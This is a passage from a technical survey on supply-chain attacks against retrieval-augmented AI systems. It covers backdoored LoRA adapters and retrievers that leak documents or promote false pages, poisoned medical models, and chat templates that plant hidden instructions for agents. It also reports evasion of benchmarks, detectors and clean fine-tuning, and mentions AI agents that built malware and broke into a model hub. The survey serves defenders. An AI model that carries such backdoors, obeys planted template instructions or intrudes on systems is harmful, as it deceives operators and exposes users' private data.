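An attacker can modify an existing adapter instead of building a useful one from scratch. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered published adapters without access to the original training data. They had a language model write sample inputs, used the original adapter to answer them, and trained a heavily poisoned version on the results. They then merged the two versions, keeping more of the original weights where those mattered most to the adapter's normal task.

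One of the adapters was designed to mask personal information, and the altered version leaked it when the trigger appeared. Another answered medical questions, and the altered version recommended a particular brand of medication when the conversation touched on an unrelated topic. The attacker could choose between a stealthier version and a stronger one:

| Adapter and version | Normal task score (original) | Success with trigger | Same behaviour without trigger |
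|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, stealthier | 0.96 (0.96) | 77% | 18% |
| Masking, stronger | 0.93 (0.96) | 87% | 62% |
| Medical, stealthier | 0.64 (0.65) | 67% | 34% |
| Medical, stronger | 0.62 (0.65) | 86% | 60% |

Judging by the last column, these backdoors would probably be hard to keep secret. If ordinary questions had the same effect as the test inputs, even the stealthier medical adapter would recommend the brand in about a third of its answers. A standard benchmark may reveal little of this, because the task scores barely changed. A masking adapter is a particularly good target because an operator would install it where the system handles private text.

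Backdooring a simple adapter can take very few examples. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained an adapter to detect malicious prompts. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the adapter labeled every malicious test prompt harmless when the trigger was present, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%. On a larger base model, with 7 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples were enough to saturate the backdoor's effect. Lelle's adapter only had to choose between two labels, which is much easier than reproducing several documents, so these results don't show how many examples a document-leaking adapter would need.

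### False answers from sound documents

An altered generator can also give harmful answers even when every document in its prompt is accurate. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to give bad advice about real patients' notes. They compared these models with ones fine-tuned on correct advice, using 200 notes that neither group had seen in training.

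With Llama 3.3 70B, recommendations for a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 100% of patients to 13%, and recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 5% to 95%. The models also wrote plausible justifications for their advice, which would make the errors harder for a patient to spot. The study put the notes in the prompt, where a RAG system would put its retrieved documents, but didn't include a retriever.

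Yang and colleagues describe the effect on general medical ability as negligible. They measured it on GPT-4o, where scores on three medical benchmarks ranged from 6.5 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher than with clean fine-tuning. The largest drop was about three times its standard error, so it probably wasn't due to chance, but an operator who saw only the final score would have no reason to suspect tampering.

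This attack has no trigger. The bad advice appears whenever someone asks about the affected subject, so an operator who tests that subject should find it. The attack also required a large share of poisoned examples. For some kinds of advice, the effect kept growing until poisoned examples made up about 75% of the training data.

Adding good documents may not correct a generator that has already learned false claims. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) examined models that had learned medical misinformation in their original training. The study's supplement describes an attempt to correct one of them, a 4-billion-parameter model, by retrieving genuine PubMed abstracts for each prompt, but this didn't significantly reduce the rate of harmful answers. The test used no more than 30 prompts and nine different abstracts, so it could easily have missed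 a moderate benefit. The model also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and one that had might have made better use of the abstracts.

### Which access controls limit the loss

Document permissions can't prevent false answers, but they can limit how much an altered generator leaks. In the notation used earlier, the answer is *y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*), where *F* is the generator and *D* is the corpus. If the software searches only the documents that a user *u* is allowed to read, the formula becomes

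*y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*ᵤ), *P*)

No change to *F* can make it reveal a retrieved document from outside *D*ᵤ, because it never receives one. Suppose a company has 200,000 documents and the attacker controls an account that can open 5,000 of them. The backdoor can reveal at most those 5,000, which the attacker could have opened anyway.

This works only if the software checks the permissions of the person asking before any text reaches the generator. Many applications could get this wrong by searching through a single service account that can read everything. Telling the generator to withhold certain documents from certain users can't replace the check, because the operator would be relying on the altered generator to enforce the rule.

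Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test access controls, so the argument for permissions rests on how the system works. That argument is strong when the checks run in ordinary software outside the model, but permissions usually apply to whole documents, so a user allowed to open an email for one harmless fact can also extract the rest of it. Permissions also don't cover anything stored in the weights. Peng and colleagues tested a setting in which the operator fine-tunes the generator on the same documents the system retrieves. A generator that memorised some of those documents could reveal them to a user who isn't permitted to retrieve them.

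On a public chatbot with no login, every visitor has the same permissions. Its corpus is safe only if the company would be willing to publish it. A customer-support assistant's corpus can include the support address and the returns policy, but not other customers' messages.

The attacker also needs to query the system, and restricting access can make this harder. If only employees can log in, an outside publisher can't enter the trigger without a stolen account or an accomplice. Query limits also slow bulk theft. At three chunks per query, copying a corpus of 10,000 chunks takes at least 3,334 queries, and in practice more because the results overlap. But an attacker who wants a particular contract may need only one query.

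Login restrictions may also fail if the system can send messages by itself. Chaudhari and colleagues describe how an assistant with an email tool could send retrieved passages to an attacker's address. An altered generator might do the same when an authorised employee happens to use the trigger, so the publisher would never have to log in. None of these studies tested that combination, but an operator who relies on logins should also restrict where the assistant can send text.

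## How altered models reach users, and what provenance checks prove

An attacker who has altered a retriever or generator still needs operators to install it. Most operators get open models from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download them. The best known is Hugging Face. When NVIDIA agreed to buy it in September 2026, it had more than 3 million models and over 200,000 companies used them, according to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

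An operator can check a model's provenance, meaning the evidence of who published a file and whether it has changed since. These checks are useful, but an attacker who publishes an altered model under their own name can pass all of them.

### From the original release to the deployed copy

Several parties can alter a model before it reaches users, as the retriever BGE-M3 shows. Its developers published the original checkpoint. Other people fine-tuned it for particular languages or for fields such as law, and some published quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Anyone can also merge several fine-tuned versions by averaging their weights, or publish an adapter to attach to the original. An operator's software then downloads one of these files by name, often automatically.

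| Stage | What happens to the weights | Where a substitution can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | The developers upload them | An attacker takes over the developers' account or imitates its name |
| Fine-tune | A third party trains them further | In the training, which outsiders can't observe |
| Quantised copy | A third party rounds them | Before or during the conversion |
| Merged model | A third party averages several versions | Through any one of those versions |
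| Adapter | A third party adds a small set of weights | In the adapter file, even if the base model is genuine |
| Download by name | Nothing | The name now leads to a different file |

Dai and colleagues found at least 355 fine-tunes and 67 quantised versions of BGE-M3, and at least 161 third-party variants of another retriever family, multilingual-e5-large. One Korean version of BGE-M3 had more than 85,000 downloads, though nothing suggests that it is unsafe. They also report that text encoders, which include most retrievers, account for over 45% of all Hugging Face downloads. That share overstates the use of retrievers, since people also use text encoders for tasks such as classification.

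A backdoor can survive merging if the attacker prepares for it. If someone averages four versions and one of them contains a malicious change Δ*W*, the merged model contains only Δ*W*/4. But Dai and colleagues cite an earlier attack, BadMerging, whose backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after merging.

### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name and upload a different model under the old address.

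An operator may notice if the original model disappears, because downloads fail until someone claims the name. A replacement is harder to notice after the model changes owners. When a company transfers a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so existing software keeps working. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the software downloads the attacker's file instead, without any interruption.

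Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face. They registered abandoned author names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers, and gained access to the machines that ran the models on both services. They also found thousands of public code repositories referencing models whose author names anyone could claim. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment.

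Security researchers did this as a demonstration and removed their code afterwards. They used executable code because it unmistakably proves access. An attacker could deliver an altered retriever the same way, and it would contain no malicious code for a scanner to find.

### Incidents on hubs

Criminals have also used model hubs to distribute malware. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the security company HiddenLayer describes a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated a genuine OpenAI release in May 2026. Its publisher copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated.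 All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, so an operator who trusted it because it was popular would have been relying on the attacker's own accounts.

Six months later, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The number of victims may be lower than the 2,400+ in the title, since Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

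All five models used GGUF, a format popular for running generators on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the generator reads. In the larger campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan in the model files and changed the templates days later so that the generators would ask users to run the trojan. In the other campaign, a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert a hidden instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This works like a backdoor with a trigger, but the attacker didn't need to train the weights.

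Pillar Security (2025) had demonstrated malicious templates more than a year earlier and notified Hugging Face. Pillar says the platforms it contacted did not consider the problem a vulnerability of their own and left users to vet the models. Hugging Face did disable the five models after the November scan, but a copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

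The same month, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran if a user let the software execute code supplied with the model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories within a day, and JFrog found no real victims.

An intruder inside the hub could do far more damage by replacing files under genuine names. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026. Hugging Face reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Dubach (2026), reviewing later disclosures, cautions that although the company found no unauthorised software change in anything it shipped, the agents may still have had the access to make one.

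None of these incidents involved a retriever with altered rankings. Liu and colleagues and Dai and colleagues made their edits in the laboratory, and both groups describe republishing on a hub only as a scenario. The lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring, because it isn't clear who would have found one. Düzgün's scan searched for malicious templates and hidden bytes, and a retriever with edited weights can contain neither. An operator whose system occasionally returned the wrong page would probably blame ordinary search errors.

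Altered generators, by contrast, circulate openly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safety restrictions removed. These models show that people routinely change a developer's weights and republish them, but they aren't evidence of secret backdoors, because their publishers advertise the change.

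### File formats and scanners

PyTorch saves weights in the pickle format by default, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone loads it. The safetensors format stores arrays of numbers, and its loader rejects a file with extra bytes after the arrays. An operator who loads weights from a safetensors file can therefore be confident that the file itself won't run embedded code.

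The safetensors format doesn't secure the other files that come with the weights. The attack in the fake OpenAI repository ran from a separate script, and a model stored as safetensors can still come with a malicious chat template in another file. The format also doesn't protect against altered weights, as Dai and colleagues point out, because a backdoored matrix is still an array of numbers.

Even a perfect malware scanner would similarly pass an edited retriever, because the edit contains no malware. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file in a repository at each commit, lists the outside code that a pickle file would import, and uses third-party scanners. These measures catch some attacks, but Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security firm uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository and the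 hub did not detect it.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one the developers published, the operator has the same file the developers hashed.

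The operator must get the published hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who can replace a model on a hub may also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it.

Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser, and signs the list of hashes. If an intruder on the hub changes any of those files, verification fails unless the intruder can also sign as the publisher.

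A valid signature shows who signed the model, so operators still have to decide whose signature to accept. The publisher of the fake OpenAI model could have validly signed it as Open-OSS. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) ties each claim about a model to the identity that attests to it, so an operator can set a rule to accept only certain identities.

Signing also can't fix problems introduced before the publisher signed the model. Google (2025) states in its announcement of model signing that the guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. If an attacker backdoors a model by poisoning a company's training data, the company will sign the model in good faith.

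Adoption of OMS, OpenSSF's model-signing standard, is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has also integrated the standard. Hugging Face's documentation menu lists signed commits, which link an upload to the uploader's key, but has no entry for OMS. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the October 2025 release of the reference software, was still labelled "alpha". A signature protects only those who check it, and OpenSSF's project page recommends verifying a model when uploading it, deploying it, or using it to build another one.

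### Pinned revisions and bills of materials

Software that requests a model by name usually receives the latest version. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, or requesting one specific revision by its commit identifier. Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, calculates this identifier from the contents. If an attacker takes over an abandoned name and uploads a different model, that model can't have the old identifier, so the pinned download should fail.

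Pinning fixes the model's revision but doesn't check whether that revision is safe, so it would have helped only partly against the trojan campaign of November 2026. An operator who had pinned a revision from before the attacker changed the template would have kept the harmless template, but the trojan was already in the file. For production systems, Saraf and Balassiano also recommend scanning the model and keeping a copy in storage the operator controls, so that deployment doesn't depend on the hub.

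A model's bill of materials lists what went into it, such as its base checkpoint, adapters and training data. If someone finds a backdoor in a fine-tune, an operator can use these lists to identify every deployed merge that contains that fine-tune. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record this lineage without cryptographic proof, according to R. Sharif's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Signing the list would show who made the claims, but the signer could still omit a component or lie about it.

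Suppose an attacker edits BGE-M3 so that questions about a company's support address return a false page. The attacker publishes it as a customer-service version under a new account, in safetensors format, with a signature and an accurate bill of materials. An operator who performs every check learns the following:

| Check | What it shows about the attacker's model |
|---|---|
| Safe file format | Loading the weights file won't run embedded code |
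| Hash | The file is the one the attacker published |
| Signature | The attacker's account signed it |
| Pinned revision | The attacker can't later replace it unnoticed |
| Bill of materials | The attacker says it comes from BGE-M3 |

All five results are true, but the retriever still has a backdoor. None of the checks shows whether the publisher's training was benign, so the operator has to trust the publisher or test how the model behaves.

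### Why a quantised copy can't match the original

Quantised copies expose another gap, because their hashes differ from the original's even when the person who made them is honest. A simple 8-bit method divides the range of weights in a matrix into equal steps and rounds each weight to a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.508 and there are 127 steps on each side of zero, each step is 0.004. A weight of 0.043 equals 10.75 steps, so the software stores 11, which represents 0.044. Similar small changes throughout the model give the file a completely different hash.

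An operator who downloads a third party's quantised BGE-M3 therefore can't check it against the original developers' hash. A signature from the third party shows who published the copy, but not that it came from the genuine model.

The operator can check a converted copy by reproducing the conversion. They verify the developers' signature on the original, run the same conversion software with the same settings, and compare the result with the published copy. Some methods use sample text to decide how to round the weights, so the operator needs that text too. Comparing the stored weights is better than comparing whole files, which may differ in harmless ways, such as a software version number. If all the weights match, the published copy was converted from the original model's weights with no added edit. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since a different version of the software could also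 cause it.

For simple rounding, a rougher comparison can work without the exact software. Rounding should move each weight by at most half a step, which is 0.002 in the example. If an attacker had changed the weight from 0.043 to 0.053 before quantising, the file would store 13 steps, or 0.052. That is 0.009 from the original, far more than rounding allows. However, some quantisation methods move certain weights further to compensate for errors elsewhere, so this test would wrongly flag copies made with them that nobody had tampered with. It would also miss changes small enough to stay within the rounding error.

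An operator who has reproduced the conversion no longer needs the third party's copy. It usually makes sense for operators to convert retrievers themselves. BGE-M3, for example, takes up only about 1.1 GB at 16 bits per weight, so an ordinary computer can convert it. The largest generators need much more memory, so operators have a better reason to download a finished copy.

Reproducing the quantised model proves where its weights came from, but it may still behave differently from the original because rounding alters so many weights. An operator should test the version they will deploy.

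Merges are also reproducible if the publisher lists the source models and the formula, because merging is arithmetic on the models' weights. Fine-tuning is much harder to reproduce because the operator would need the same training data in the same order, the same random choices and often similar hardware, and publishers rarely release all of these details. Lineage is therefore easier to verify for mechanical conversions than for training, which is where a publisher can most easily add a backdoor.

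### What the original publishers can do

Developers can reduce demand for third-party copies by publishing their own signed quantised versions. They can also keep control of old account names after moving their models elsewhere. A thief could also use stolen passwords or access tokens to replace a genuine model. In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced a way for automated systems to publish models without storing a long-lived token, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The previous month, it added a filter that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies, which makes original models easier to find. The filter can't verify that the account behind an apparent original is genuine.

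A publisher can also gate a release, so that users must accept terms or request approval before downloading. Gating gives the publisher a record of who obtained the weights and may deter some attackers. But an attacker needs only one copy, and anyone with approval can pass the file on. Gating also doesn't help a victim recognise an altered version on another account, and it might lead impatient users to download ungated copies from strangers. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* describes a July 2026 letter in which supporters of open weights, including NVIDIA and Hugging Face, acknowledged that developers have less control over a model once they release its weights.

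Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist later changes. In one approach, called tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that it fails. A simplified version of the objective is

*L* = *L*clean(θ) − λ · *L*harm(*A*(θ))

Here θ denotes the weights, and *A*(θ) denotes the weights after the simulated attack. *L*harm measures how badly the attacked model performs a harmful task. Minimising *L* keeps the model good at ordinary work while making it as bad as possible at the harmful task after tampering.

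Research on this method has focused on harmful capabilities in generators, such as helping someone make a weapon. Developers care about this problem because Hugging Face hosts thousands of unrestricted models. The problem also suits the method, because a developer can name the harmful task in advance and write a loss for it.

A retriever offers no such clear target, because contrastive training links a question to a wrong page the same way it links one to a right page. A retriever that resisted all new pairings would resist the attacker, but it would probably also resist being adapted to Korean or to legal documents, and allowing such adaptation is a major reason for releasing the weights. A developer could try to protect a few predictable questions, but can't anticipate the support address of every company that might use the model.

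Attackers could republish a model maliciously even if nobody could fine-tune it. They could leave the weights unchanged and add a malicious script or chat template, or they could train a different model and publish it under a similar name. Protection built into the genuine weights does not help an operator who has downloaded a different file, and the operator will discover the substitution only by checking the file against the real publisher's hash or signature.

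## Testing and repairing a downloaded model

Suppose an operator has downloaded a Korean version of BGE-M3 that passes every provenance check but comes from a publisher they know nothing about. The operator can test the model, try to repair it, or replace it.

### What benchmarks miss

The obvious test for a downloaded model is a standard benchmark. Dai and colleagues edited Contriever for one target question and ran it on 13 datasets from BEIR, a widely used collection of retrieval tests. They reported a difference of under 1% from the original model, and most of their figures match that. But a score for how high the first relevant document ranks fell by 2.0 points out of 100 on a fact-checking dataset and rose by 2.8 on questions about COVID-19. Scores changed more when they edited GTE, which lost 2.3 to 3.5 points on Natural Questions, and when they edited Contriever for 25 questions at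 once, which lowered its score on HotpotQA by up to 5.2 points.

Even a five-point drop probably wouldn't alarm someone testing a third-party version, since honest fine-tuning can move scores that much.

Benchmarks miss backdoors because they report averages. One trigger word lowered the F1 score of one of Xu and colleagues' retrievers by about 26 points on TriviaQA, but the word occurs in 0.8% of the questions, so its expected effect on the overall score is 0.008 × 26, or about 0.2 points. If the attacker has targeted specific questions and the benchmark contains none of them, the score reflects only the edit's side effects.

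### Comparing the variant with its base

An operator who knows which official model the variant came from can compare the two. They embed the same corpus with both models, run a few thousand real questions through each, and check by hand the questions where the two sets of results overlap least.

Many of these differences will be harmless. A model fine-tuned for Korean, for example, is meant to rank Korean documents differently from its base model. Dai and colleagues' version of TrojanRAG shows how hard it can be to tell harmless differences from signs of a backdoor. After training on Natural Questions, the backdoored retriever's ranking score rose by 7.2 points on that dataset and fell by about 4 on HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They argue that these shifts make it distinguishable from a clean reference model. The shifts do distinguish the two, but a clean specialist model could easily show the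 same pattern of improving on its own subject and getting worse elsewhere.

Counting how often each document appears may be more informative. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the Pavia Cathedral article, the original retrievers didn't return the article for any of the 1,000 test questions in each dataset. The altered retrievers returned it for 18 to 27 of them even when nobody had inserted the trigger, although a few of those questions may already have contained the trigger word. This increase would be easy to spot in a list of documents sorted by change in frequency. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test, and it would work less well against their other backdoors, which promote many different passages.

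Comparing vectors may also reveal an edit. Because DisarmRAG mostly moves the planted document's vector, an operator whose corpus already contains that document could embed every chunk with both the downloaded model and the original, then look for the chunk whose vector moved furthest. This should work best on a lightly edited copy, because ordinary fine-tuning moves every vector. If the attacker plants the document later, the operator will find nothing unless they repeat the check on new documents. None of these studies tested this check.

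### How many questions to test

A comparison can reveal a backdoor only if some test question activates it. If a share *p* of real questions contains the trigger, the probability that *n* randomly chosen questions all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of questions with the trigger | 1,000 tested | 3,000 tested | 10,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
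| 0.01% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If a fraction *p* of questions trigger the backdoor, the operator needs to test about 3/*p* questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At a rate of 0.1%, that is 3,000 questions. A test of 1,000 could easily miss the backdoor, which would still affect about ten questions a day in a service that answers 10,000 daily.

The formula assumes that the operator recognises every triggered result as wrong. If they recognise only half, the effective rate is *p*/2, and the chance of missing a 0.1% trigger in 3,000 questions rises from 5% to 22%. Triggered results are hard to recognise because search systems often return poor results for reasons other than tampering.

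Random sampling also can't find a secret string that no ordinary user would type. For questions an attacker would obviously want to target, such as the one about the support address, the operator should write many phrasings and check the results by hand.

### How backdoor detectors work

Researchers have developed detectors that check for signs of a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. Xu and colleagues adapted seven of them to retrievers. Most came from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories.

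Some detectors look for unusual internal representations. If a trigger pushes questions toward the wrong documents, the vectors of those questions may lie apart from the rest. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which a set of question vectors varies most and gives a high score to any question far along that direction. Activation Clustering splits the vectors into two groups and flags the smaller one as suspicious.

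Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO are designed to reconstruct the trigger. In the retriever version, the defender uses gradients to search for an artificial word that shifts question embeddings far in the suspect model but not in a clean reference model. The detector then flags questions containing words similar to that word. The study ran the same code separately for each method, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

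Other detectors make a small change to a question, such as adding a harmless word or combining it with half of another question, and measure how much the retrieval results or the question's vector change. For questions that contain the backdoor's trigger, the difference may be unusually large, or unusually small if the backdoor keeps forcing the same document into first place.

The main test used 1,000 unmodified questions from MuSiQue, 30 of which contained the trigger word. Xu and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered question a higher score than a random ordinary one. Random guessing would score 50%. They counted separation in either direction, so the table shows how well each detector would do if the operator knew whether high or low scores were suspicious.

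| Detector | What it examines | Backdoor that hides evidence | Backdoor that promotes one article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Question vectors | 97% | 90% |
| Activation Clustering | Question vectors | 91% | 85% |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructed trigger | 88% | 75% |
| PICCOLO | Reconstructed trigger | 90% | 77% |
| Top-*k* instability | Results after adding a word | 95% | 84% |
| STRIP | Results after mixing questions | 71% | 72% |
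| RAP | Vector after adding a word | 61% | 56% |

Five of the seven detectors separated triggered questions well for the first backdoor and somewhat less well for the second. These results are encouraging, given that the detectors had no labels for which questions contained the trigger.

The detectors can't yet test a downloaded model, because they score questions, not the retriever. Every set of vectors has a direction of greatest variation, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Questions that share a word also tend to share a subject, so a clean retriever might group them together too. Scores for an unaltered retriever would show how much of the separation comes from the backdoor, but Xu and colleagues don't report any.

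The direction problem is also serious in practice. For the backdoor that promoted one article, the direction of Activation Clustering's scores changed between runs, so its AUROC averaged only 68% when high scores always counted as suspicious, compared with the 85% in the table.

False alarms would add to the operator's work. Suppose a detector catches every triggered question and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 0.1% of 10,000 questions contain the trigger, the operator has to review about 510 flagged questions to find the ten that contain the trigger.

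Xu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can substantially weaken most of these signals before publishing the retriever, while the backdoor keeps working.

Dai and colleagues argue that reconstructing DisarmRAG's trigger would be nearly impossible, though they didn't test this. The argument is plausible because reconstruction searches for a short trigger that changes the model's behaviour across many questions, whereas DisarmRAG responds to a few complete questions and their close rewordings.

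### Reading the weights

An operator can also inspect the weights without running any queries. Dai and colleagues tried this on their edited Contriever by comparing the singular values of the altered matrices with those of the originals. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The two sets were almost identical, and the team concluded that the edit leaves no detectable trace in them.

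An operator who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the downloaded copy. The difference would be zero in every untouched layer and a low-rank matrix in the edited ones, which would prove that someone had changed the model. It wouldn't prove malice if the publisher had announced a fine-tune, since a benign LoRA adapter also produces low-rank differences. The operator would still need to find out what the change does.

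Testing generators for backdoors has become much easier in the past year. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, extract the main directions of the difference, and translate each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. They built five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and tested 12 variations. In 11, their best method put a word naming the backdoor's behaviour in the top ten.

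They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in these controls, so a high rank showed that the model had learned to recognize the word, but not that the word caused harmful behavior. An operator would therefore have to test each candidate. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried.

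Other recent results are also good, within limits:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered an exact piece of the trigger from the weights in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were small, and the method did worse when the attacker had prepared for it.
- Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 statistics and trained a simple classifier on them. It sorted unseen adapters into benign and poisoned with 100% accuracy for three model families. The classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds, so its accuracy on a new type of attack is uncertain.
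- Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner prompts a generator to reveal training examples it has memorised, then searches them for repeated text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and it found working triggers in most of six models trained to write insecure code.

The scanner depends on a trigger with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by a meaning, specifically an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the subject, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. Detectors can also fail on types of backdoor they weren't designed for. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested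 the detector BEAT on one such type, and BEAT achieved a high AUROC in only one of six configurations.

These weight-based methods suit generators better than retrievers, which output a vector instead of words. They may also work poorly on a generator that leaks documents, because a backdoor that copies other text may have no characteristic vocabulary to find. Nobody has reported testing them on RAGLeak.

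### Why clean fine-tuning can fail

An operator who suspects a backdoor might try to train it away on ordinary examples. The mathematics of a single layer shows why this can fail. Suppose a clean example produces the input *x* to a layer, and *h* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight matrix by

Δ*W* = −η*hx*ᵀ

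If a triggered question produces the input *k*, its output changes by −η*h*(*x* · *k*). This change can be small because the model already handles clean examples well, which makes *h* small, and because a triggered input may look very different from a clean one, which makes *x* · *k* small. Any change is also in the direction that improves the clean answer, which may not be the direction that undoes the backdoor.

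Xu and colleagues tested this repair on an altered E5 retriever, training it on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 passes. They also tried pruning the model first, which meant removing the 30% of weights closest to zero. For each method, the table gives the answer quality (F1) of the version that performed best on triggered questions.

| Retriever | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, with trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, with trigger |
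|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |

The gap between ordinary and triggered questions was still 29 to 30 points on HotpotQA and 23 to 24 on TriviaQA. Longer training didn't consistently help. Pruning small weights removes a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on those weights, and nothing in an attacker's training ensures that it does. The study didn't test more selective pruning, which removes units according to how they respond to inputs.

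RAGLeak also survived clean fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that the altered generators still leaked medical dialogues for 89% to 100% of triggered queries, at most two points lower than before. On emails and code, the rates were between 54% and 86%, although many code queries pass the threshold even without a backdoor. The repair had some effect in places, such as for Qwen on code, where the average overlap between recovered and original text fell from 0.87 to 0.60, not far above the benign model's 0.46.

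Repair is more promising once the operator knows the trigger. They can then add it to training questions paired with the right documents or answers, so that the training acts on *k* directly.

### Removing a backdoor by planting another

Several groups have tried to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explains why this might also remove the unknown backdoor. Different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a generator, so removing one may disable the mechanism the other relies on.

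Planting a known backdoor in a model and then training the model to ignore it has worked well for removing unknown backdoors from some generators. In 115 experiments on language-model agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the planting erased about 56% of the unknown backdoors and the training removed almost all the rest. When a model contained several backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. These results are much better than those of clean fine-tuning on RAGLeak, but the backdoors were different, and Chen and colleagues didn't test any dedicated removal method.

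The same idea failed on Xu and colleagues' retriever. They successfully planted and removed the new association, which worked for 100% of the training pairs they checked before removal and 0% after. But the original backdoor remained, and answers to triggered questions were slightly worse than before at every stage they measured. They had adapted the procedure from image classification, so a version designed for retrievers might do better.

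### Retraining from a trusted base

An operator can avoid the problem by discarding the suspect weights and fine-tuning the official base model instead. This removes the attacker's changes, leaving only the risks from the base model and the new training data.

Training a replacement retriever may take no more work than repairing a backdoored one. Xu and colleagues' attempted repairs used as many clean examples as the backdoored retriever's original training, but took at least five passes instead of two. An operator with enough data to attempt the repair could therefore have trained a replacement in less time. Repair also requires re-embedding the corpus, because fine-tuning changes the vectors.

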